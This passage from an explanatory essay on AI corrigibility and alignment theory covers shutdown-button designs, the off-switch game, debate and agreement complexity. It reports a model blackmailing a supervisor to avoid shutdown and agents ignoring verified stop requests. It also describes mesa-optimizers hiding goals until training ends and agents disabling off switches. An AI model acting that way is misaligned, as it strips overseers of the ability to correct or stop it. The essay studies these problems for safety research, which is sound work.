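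Turning this count into a probability requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that did well in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related work by Alexander Turner and colleagues: what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. These are good reasons not to predict how trained systems will behave by counting reward functions. Thorstad adds that an agent may also care about people's wishes, which could outweigh its interest in staying on. But someone has to give the agent that concern, which the diamond maximizer lacks.

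### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. In his scenario, a person keeps a finger on the detonator for explosives that would destroy the AI, in case it turns against people. If the AI does not care whether the explosives go off, it has no reason to complicate its plans by seizing the detonator.

Let u be the AI's utility function, and let E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>0</sub> be the possible worlds that share a history up to a certain moment, after which the explosives go off in E<sub>1</sub> but not in E<sub>0</sub>. Let U(E) be the average utility of a set of worlds E. For each world ω in E<sub>1</sub>, the new utility function is

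v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E<sub>1</sub>) + U(E<sub>0</sub>)

and everywhere else it is the same as u. The average of v over E<sub>1</sub> is now U(E<sub>0</sub>), so the AI expects the same utility either way. Nobody needs to understand u to make this change.

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent has a normal utility function U<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and a function U<sub>S</sub> that rewards a safe shutdown. It takes an action a, sees whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. It maximizes U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody does, where

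f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

The compensation f(a) is the utility the agent would have expected without the press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. The table applies this to the diamond maximizer, again with a 30% chance that someone presses the button. Disabling the button or pressing it reduces the amount of diamond by 1 tonne, and either action nearly always works.

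| Utility of a safe shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 70 | 99 | 0 |
| Fixed at 200 | 130 | 99 | 200 |
| Set by the compensation formula | 100 | 99 | 99 |

If shutdown has a low fixed value for the agent, it disables the shutdown button, and if the value is high, it presses the button itself. Compensation makes shutdown worth as much as the agent expects to get by continuing, so it leaves the button alone. If the agent initially expects 100 from continuing, a fixed value of 100 would also work at first, but the agent's prospects change as it operates. An agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate the compensation at every step.

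#### Why compensation is not enough

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets out what the method should achieve. The agent should want to keep its switch in working order, and should want neither to prevent people from pressing it nor to cause them to. Compensation fails to give the agent any reason to maintain the switch. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey a stop command would cost 1 tonne of diamond:

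- If the machines obey, the agent expects 99 tonnes without a press. Compensation makes a press worth 99 too.
- If the machines ignore the command, it expects 100 tonnes without a press. After a press they run on dangerously, which U<sub>S</sub> scores at −1,000, but the compensation rises to 1,100, so a press is worth 100.

The agent therefore builds machines that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that it would not accept even the smallest loss to preserve its shutdown behaviour, including any loss that arises when it rewrites its own code. They mention another version, by Armstrong, that avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

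The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because 10 is more than 5. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

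Armstrong's 2010 formula calculates compensation separately for each history, so after tails the agent would receive only the value of tails. Once the arm exists, however, tails without a press has zero probability, so the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong saw this danger and recommended making the explosives depend on something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. But the agent can influence an operator's decision to press a button.

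Even with a better formula, someone would have to define what counts as a safe shutdown. An agent running a construction site might endanger people by stopping every crane at once, while dismantling what it has built could take days.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for utility maximizers that comes closer to the original aims. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes and that agents have an incentive to protect its key elements. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no harm. Soares and colleagues worry that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem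 is not so serious, but it is most worrying for an agent that plans well and cannot reach the shutdown button itself.

### The off-switch game

Compensation at best makes an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot's goal is to maximize a person's utility, but it is unsure how much the person would value a particular action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, because the person knows the payoff and the robot does not. The robot can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

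Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a fully informed person allows the action only if it is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational in this sense, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

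Because people make mistakes, a robot that is confident its action is good may do better by not waiting for approval. Suppose a good action is worth +10 and the person wrongly stops 10% of good actions. If the robot knows the action is good, waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10. Now suppose the robot is unsure, a bad action is worth −20, and the person always stops bad actions. If the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 9p and acting is worth 30p − 20, so the robot bypasses the person once p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Bypassing the person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

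When the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they give the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is less certain of the action's value, or if the person's decisions depend more reliably on that value.

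A designer who tried to keep the robot uncertain forever would make it worse at its job, because the robot would have to ignore what it could learn. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, favour an approach called assistance games, in which a robot defers to people because they know something it does not. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains MIRI's objection to this approach, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them.

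The robot may disable its off switch even before it learns whether the action is good. Suppose it could research whether the action is worth +10 or −20. It would then act only if the action was good, which is worth 6 on average. Deferring to a person who wrongly stops one good action in ten is worth only 5.4. The robot therefore does better to disable the switch first, then do the research and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information.

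Unlimited computing power would let the robot draw every conclusion its data supports, and more data would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* considers the extreme case of an agent that receives a perfect description of the universe. People's true utility function is somewhere in that description, so the agent would have nothing more to learn about it.

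However, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that what the robot concludes from people's behaviour also depends on the assumptions its designers gave it. If these assumptions are right, the fully updated robot pursues what people want and overrules them only when they are mistaken. If the assumptions are wrong, the robot becomes confident in a false account of human values and dismisses people's objections as errors.

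Soares and colleagues described such a case in 2015. Programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can simply express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is uncertain only about details, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. If anyone tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, it would resist. The 2022 post has a similar example, an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It may try to learn which colour people like, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

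A robot with unlimited computing power can still have reason to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might know a person's utility function exactly and still lack some fact that the person has. For example, a construction robot that doesn't know a gas pipe runs under the site should listen to someone who does. The robot will defer only as long as people have relevant information that it cannot get elsewhere, which may not be long if it is capable.

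### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Some designs do not depend on the agent being uncertain about what people want. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show which assumptions about an agent's preferences make this difficult.

The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause it. Most of the conditions seem harmless. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. The most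 doubtful condition is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would have no reason to influence the button, but the second theorem shows that this is difficult to achieve in a useful agent whose preferences are "complete". Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might collect between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts in a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, because if it is indifferent between four facts in a short life and three in a long one, it must prefer five in a short life to three in a long one. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference and so a reason to influence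 the button.

The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its shutdown button. A useful fact-collecting agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. If it places no value on merely being on, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it collecting the 101. Extra computing power makes this problem worse if the agent uses that power to plan further ahead.

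Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button would be reliable. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering it encountered in training, and later discover that it could build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would take it seriously. This shows that the theorem does not apply to every agent. But the request gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent already cares about the harm or about people's wishes, so the reply depends on the same conditions as the off-switch game.

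#### Gaps between preferences

Thornley suggests giving up completeness by allowing an agent to have preferential gaps, where it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. If one option is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Suppose the fact-collecting agent compares lives of the same length by the number of facts, but has a gap between any short life and any long one. It can still work well within a given lifetime, and a few extra facts never give it a reason to change how long it lives.

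Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in 2026. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. Training rewarded them for choosing each game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100, while an agent that picks the two lengths equally often averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Some loss is probably unavoidable for an agent that does not care how long it runs. Corrigibility also requires more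 than incomplete preferences provide. Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues require an agent to repair its shutdown button, and an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no obvious reason to do that.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Another way to stop a large reward from outweighing obedience is to rank the agent's aims. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty and incomplete preferences with a utility in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers by giving five scores very different weights. The scores, from highest weight to lowest, are for deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects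 and doing the task. Nayebi keeps the list short partly because a separate result suggests that agreeing on many objectives is difficult even for agents with unlimited computing power.

Suppose the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. The deference score is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so acting without approval loses 200 points. It could gain at most 120 points for truthfulness, 50 for caution and 20 for the task, a total of 190, so the agent waits. Nayebi proves that the best policy in one round of the off-switch game always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch usable, however certain the agent is and even if the person makes mistakes. This avoids fully updated deference because the agent gets its points for waiting regardless of what it knows.

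The one-round theorem follows almost directly from the weights, since an agent that gains more by waiting than it could gain from everything else will wait. The theorem also assumes that a person must approve every action. Nayebi shows that corrigibility does not guarantee good results, because a person may approve something harmful. The results are good on average if the person reliably stops harmful actions and shutting down is not itself harmful.

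The guarantee for many rounds is much more limited. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, and it allows for errors in planning and in the learned scores. Unlimited computing power could eliminate the planning errors, but the errors in the scores depend on the data. The theorem also requires three safety margins to exceed

2(α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>) γ / (1 − γ)

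where α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> are the weights in descending order, B is the largest value the task can have, and γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. One of the margins is always smaller than α<sub>4</sub>. The first four weights add up to more than 4α<sub>4</sub>, so the margin would have to exceed 8α<sub>4</sub> γ / (1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is less than 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. A better proof might extend it to patient agents, but the gap fits Thornley's finding that patience and safe shutdown pull against each other.

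Nayebi treats getting accurate scores as an ordinary machine-learning problem and suggests, for example, measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy. But for an agent that searches every plan, a score that only resembles truthfulness has the same weakness as an incomplete definition of deception. The halting problem also rules out a general check on agents that attackers may have altered, although Nayebi shows that people can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

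### What trained models do

Today's AI models learn from examples and feedback, not from a written utility function, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the agents in these theorems. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a trained model can resist shutdown in at least one invented situation, but it does not measure how often models do so in ordinary work.

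Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured this more broadly. They inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents doing programming tasks, then gave each record to a model to see what it would do next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 tests.

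The models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming tasks. The rate was 1.4% on records of real developers' conversations, which outside judges found harder to recognize as tests. Rates varied widely between models. In the developers' conversations, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with public weights, ignored 18.2% of the plain instructions to stop, while four of the seven models complied every time.

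In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a request to stop mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. These responses resemble the theoretical argument that an unfinished task gives an agent a reason to continue, but the models' stated reasons may not have caused their behaviour.

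Biyani and colleagues also removed the signature check. In a further test, they hid a false request to stop in files that the model would read while working. The model should ignore this request and keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
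| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Models that readily obey their operators tend to obey impostors too if they cannot check who is asking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but none of the requests it could verify. Much of its apparent resistance was therefore probably caution about who sent the requests.

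These tests cover only part of corrigibility. In most of the failures on the programming tasks, the model tried to keep working, and the researchers did not run the commands the models proposed. The tests also did not check whether a model would repair a broken shutdown switch, give its helpers one, or accept a change to its goals. A model that stops when its operator tells it to may still fail at any of these. The compensated agent, for example, shuts down on request but builds machines that nobody can stop.

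## Problems that the two-way split does not sort cleanly

Some alignment problems belong neither with those that unlimited computing power would solve nor with those it would leave unsolved. One appears only when a predictor has vast computing power. Others depend on which of several parties has the computing power, or on how many questions a person has time to answer.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

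Solomonoff induction weighs programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run. Its hypotheses therefore include short programs that simulate entire universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of those universes. Christiano argued in 2016 that such life could gain influence over the predictor. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument at length:

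1. Beings in a simple universe discover that it is simple. They realize that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction, in any universe, gives some weight to programs that simulate theirs and read off an easily described part of it, such as one location at regular intervals.
2. They take control of that part and use it to broadcast what a predictor elsewhere would observe.
3. As long as the broadcast matches the real observations, the program that simulates them keeps its weight.
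4. At an important moment they broadcast something false. If their program has enough weight, it changes the prediction, and people who rely on the prediction may do what the beings want, such as running a piece of code that the beings designed.

The outcome depends on how long the beings' program is compared with an ordinary one. Both programs have to identify our universe and the location in it where the data comes from. The beings' program also has to describe their own universe, but it can specify the location in fewer bits, because the beings have no reason to output data from places such as the inside of a star. Specifying one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, while specifying one square metre on one of a trillion inhabited Earth-sized planets takes about 89.

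That saving of 179 bits would more than offset the 16 bytes, or 128 bits, that Xu roughly estimates it takes to describe the beings' universe. Xu bases this estimate on the Game of Life, a very simple set of rules for cells on a grid. But Xu thinks the true figure could be as high as 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, in which case the beings' program would have almost no weight.

Cohen and Hutter object in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an ordinary program can make the same saving. If the beings choose at random among important worlds that they could exploit, a program could make the same random choice directly, without the beings. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

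This is a strong reply, but the direct program would need a definition of an important world, or at least of an inhabited one. A universe with simple laws might produce beings who know what is important without any code that defines it. Cole Wyeth gave up some earlier scepticism partly for a related reason in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it treats it as a surprising coincidence that its data comes from a robot's camera and not from a random cloud of dust. Beings who care only about decision makers would explain the coincidence.

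Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The beings would have to evolve fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a late moment in their history. They would also need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. And if they intervene only at moments with short descriptions, their interventions must become rarer over time, because descriptions of 20 bits or less can pick out only about two million moments, however long history lasts.

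Xu considers several other objections. One is that a program that predicts correctly and then lies might seem longer than one that always predicts correctly. But the beings decide on their own to lie, so the lie needs no extra code. Another is that rival civilizations might cancel one another out. But a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that the simplest civilization might dominate, or 100 equal rivals might each intervene only 1% of the time.

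The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error offers little protection. A program that makes a definite false prediction loses all its weight, so the beings cannot lie often, but one lie at the right moment may be enough. Before that lie, their program and the ordinary one make identical predictions, so data collected beforehand cannot be used to distinguish them.

A small computer never has this problem, because it cannot simulate universes. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed excluding programs that run for too long. Another pointed out that this would probably exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The first commenter replied that scientists also predict with approximations that take little computation.

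Wentworth observed that a designer with unlimited computing power can use some other method. But the designer still lacks a specification, in this case a prior that accounts for the predictor's own place in the world.

Predictors more ordinary than Solomonoff induction may have this problem too. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that Christiano's case for the prior being malign depends little on Solomonoff induction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a trained model that treats its data as coming from a simulation, perhaps because a future hostile AI would run many simulations of the model. The model might then predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to change the simulated world, whatever question its users ask.

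### Goals that training produces by accident

Developers train AI systems largely because they cannot write the programs they want. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may have a goal nobody intended. For example, if every warehouse used to train a delivery robot has a green door on its loading bay, a program that heads for green doors will score as well as one that heads for loading bays.

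In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a learned program a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. They say such a program would hide its goal only if it expected that training might change it and that this threat would eventually end.

The program does not have to be right, or even confident, that training will end. Suppose it can either pursue its own goal now for a gain of 1, after which training will remove the goal, or behave as the developers want and gain 1,000 if training ever ends. Even if it estimates only a 1% chance that training will end, waiting has an expected gain of 10, compared with 1 for acting now.

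Developers could try to catch such a program by repeatedly faking the end of training. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly. Training usually makes errors rarer, but a program that is waiting for training to end needs only one error and can make it where it does the most damage.

With unlimited computing power, developers could write the planner themselves, as Hutter did with AIXI. The rule for ranking outcomes would be in the code, so training could not replace it by accident.

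But searching over programs comes up again in two places. First, AIXI builds its world model by weighing every program, which is how Christiano's beings gain their influence. One commenter on Wyeth's post worried that such a search might find a "mesa-inductor", a program that predicts well but has goals of its own and can wait as long as it likes before lying. Second, developers who cannot write down the goal may try to learn it by searching for a program that fits examples, and that program may again be about green doors instead of the goal they intended.

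Cohen and Hutter doubt that a program inside a predictor would plot against people. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a subroutine that decides what the predictor should pay attention to, to make it accurate, would try to take control of humanity to get more resources. To do this, the subroutine would need a model of how its choices affect the outside world, but none of its choices has ever had a visible effect there before the calculation finished. A model in which its choices affect only the calculation is simpler and fits its past observations equally well, so Cohen and Hutter expect the subroutine to use that one.

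This argument concerns systems that learn to imitate people, and it is fairly convincing for a subroutine with such a short-term aim. It is less reassuring about a system that developers train to act in the world, because that system's choices do have visible effects there.

This problem comes partly from a lack of specification and partly from a lack of data. Data from a few warehouses with red doors would show whether the robot had learned the right goal. But if a program behaves well until training ends, the data that would reveal its goal comes only after training, which is too late.

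### A weak judge and a powerful prover

Even if an AI system can solve a problem, people may be unable to check its answer. Theorists model this with an interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that does not trust it. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that for every problem in the class PSPACE, the prover can convince the verifier of the right answer and has almost no chance of passing off a wrong one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes astronomically long.

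In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. One of their examples involves counting prime numbers.

Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and Bob disagrees. The judge asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. She gives 41,538 and 36,960, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was wrong, at least one of her two counts must be wrong at every stage, so Bob can always lead her to a false claim about a single number. If it was right, she can answer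 correctly at every stage.

For primes below 10<sup>300</sup>, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds. The debaters would need impossibly large computers, but the judge would only have to do some addition and test one number. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call such results "analogies only" because they do not expect practical learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

#### Why a human judge breaks the standard theorem

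One unlimited prover is enough for PSPACE, but a second debater may still be needed when the calculation depends on human judgement. The proof of IP = PSPACE rewrites the entire calculation as equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. This requires a complete description of the calculation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate theorem still holds when the calculation can query an oracle, but the single-prover theorem does not.

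A contract might have 10,000 clauses and be acceptable only if a lawyer would accept every one. If one clause is bad and a single prover claims they are all fine, a lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. Giving the prover more computing power does not help the lawyer, because no calculation can replace the lawyer's opinion. In a debate, the opponent names the bad clause and the lawyer reads only that one.

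Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover can work efficiently for every calculation of this kind. They then identify cases where one prover is enough, including "robust" calculations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. If the verdict on the contract could be wrong only when at least 5% of the prover's answers were wrong, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding an error. Chen and colleagues extend these spot checks to calculations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. They argue that important verdicts should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. But a contract that one clause can ruin is not robust, and neither is a long plan with one disastrous step.

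#### Counting the judge's time

Later work on debate measures human effort directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider calculations that might need human judgement at almost every step. They prove that if people always answer the same question the same way, a debate needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the calculation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many parts of the transcript a judge has to look at. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to keep the number of human judgements low.

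Chen and colleagues point out that these savings require the debaters to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. A dishonest debater may also present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. An opponent with unlimited computing power could find any flaw that calculation can reveal, so this difficulty comes from limited computing power.

But more powerful debaters do not improve the lawyer's opinion of the disputed clause. The theorems define the right answer by what the black box, here the lawyer, returns, so if the lawyer misjudges the clause, even a perfect debate ends with the wrong verdict. Debate therefore addresses a shortage of human attention and assumes that people can specify a good answer by recognizing one.

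### The cost of reaching agreement

People and AI systems may also need to exchange a lot of information before they agree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational agents with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long a conversation they would need. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. To come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need on the order of

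1 / (δε²)

messages, no matter how much each of them knows. To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need about 1,000, and each message can be as short as two bits.

The shared prior keeps the conversation short. As long as the two agents are still likely to disagree, each announcement raises the average of the square of an agent's estimate, taken over everything that might be true, by at least δε². This average can never exceed 1, so it can rise by that amount at most 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson had expected long conversations to explain why honest people disagree, but concluded that the explanation has to lie in where different priors come from.

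Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a shared prior. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives, each of which depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves that, up to a constant factor, it is enough for them to exchange

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

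messages. The first term is the cost of arriving at a shared prior, and the second is the cost of reaching agreement from there.

The first term comes from counting how often the agents can learn something. An agent's knowledge divides the D states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a group. A surprising message splits a group. Each agent's groups can be split at most D − 1 times, and in the worst case each split takes on the order of N messages. For N agents, the total is on the order of N²D messages for each objective.

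#### A task with 30 unknown facts

Suppose one person and one AI have to agree about one objective that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, which gives 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible states. The table omits constant factors and again requires agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability.

| Result | Situation | Size of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, enough | Shared prior | 1,000 messages |
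| Nayebi, enough | Different priors | 4.3 billion messages |
| Nayebi, necessary in the worst case | Different priors, restricted methods | 2.1 billion bits |
| Nayebi, necessary in the worst case | Different priors, any method | 13 bits |

At one message a second, 4.3 billion messages would take 136 years, and each further yes-or-no fact would double the time. But Nayebi proves only that this many messages are enough. The lower limit for all methods does not depend on D. D appears in a lower limit only for methods in which each bit changes the probabilities by at most a fixed factor and the agents construct a shared prior in a particular way. The figure in the table assumes a distance of 0.5 between the agents' priors. Nayebi presented the results with the same restriction in June 2026.

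*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives further reason to doubt that a large task space must require long conversations between agents. Under its protocols, the length of a conversation depends only on how closely the agents have to agree. Nayebi lists this work among the approaches that do not assume a shared prior.

The lower limit that applies to every method is MN² log(1/ε) bits, so it grows with the number of objectives. If each of the 2<sup>30</sup> states had its own objective, the person and the AI would have to exchange about 14 billion bits. Two computers could do this in a few minutes over an ordinary internet connection, but a person who answered one yes-or-no question a second would need about 450 years. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values and that designers should choose a small set of objectives. However, the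 limit describes the worst case, in which learning about one objective reveals nothing about the others, and human values probably have more structure than that.

Some disagreements may persist even with unlimited computing power. If two agents know the same facts and differ only in their priors, neither learns anything new from hearing the other's estimate, so it is hard to see how exchanging estimates could lead them to agree.

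Aaronson doubts that people have good grounds for differing in this way. Two people presumably had the same prior before whatever first made their views diverge, such as having different kindergarten teachers. Someone who knows that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion has little reason to prefer the one they have. This reasoning is harder to apply to a person and a machine whose prior a programmer chose.

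Computing power does matter when agents have too little of it. Nayebi considers two limited agents who share a prior and must converse in a way that an observer could not easily distinguish from a conversation between perfect reasoners. Even with very loose requirements, the guarantee allows for a number of calculation steps that is more than ten trillion digits long. Unlimited computing power removes this problem, but human attention is still limited, because people can exchange only so many messages, and someone still has to specify the AI's starting prior.

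### Agents inside the world they model

Embedded agents, which are part of the world they model, raise both a computing problem and a specification problem. Such an agent cannot have unlimited computing power relative to its world, because a bigger computer is also a bigger thing to model. The wider set of worlds in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not change this. Cohen and Hutter deny that a better understanding of embedded agents would change the basic form of a world model. To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would follow from actions it will not take, so its model needs inputs that the laws of physics inside the model do not determine. Cohen and Hutter are probably right about this, but designers still lack a specification of how those inputs relate to a physical computer that the agent's own actions could damage.

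### Four separate resources

Computing power, data, human attention and specification are separate resources. A company that wants an AI to approve its contracts needs all four. With enough computing power, the AI can work out the consequences of each clause. It needs data to know whether a supplier is close to bankruptcy. It also needs lawyers to answer its questions, and their time is limited. Someone has to specify what makes a contract acceptable and which prior the AI should start from.

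One resource can sometimes substitute for another. Debate uses the debaters' computing power to reduce how much attention the judge needs. When lawyers answer questions, they use their attention to produce data about what the company wants, although the AI still needs assumptions to interpret their answers. In the case with 30 unknown facts, specifying a shared prior reduces the number of messages known to be enough from 4.3 billion to about 1,000.

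The test assumes unlimited computing power but leaves other resources limited, so a problem can also remain because a person doesn't have time to read 10,000 clauses.

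## Does the split show where the difficulty of alignment lies?

Some researchers have used the split between the two kinds of problem to decide what to work on. Their reasoning is roughly this:

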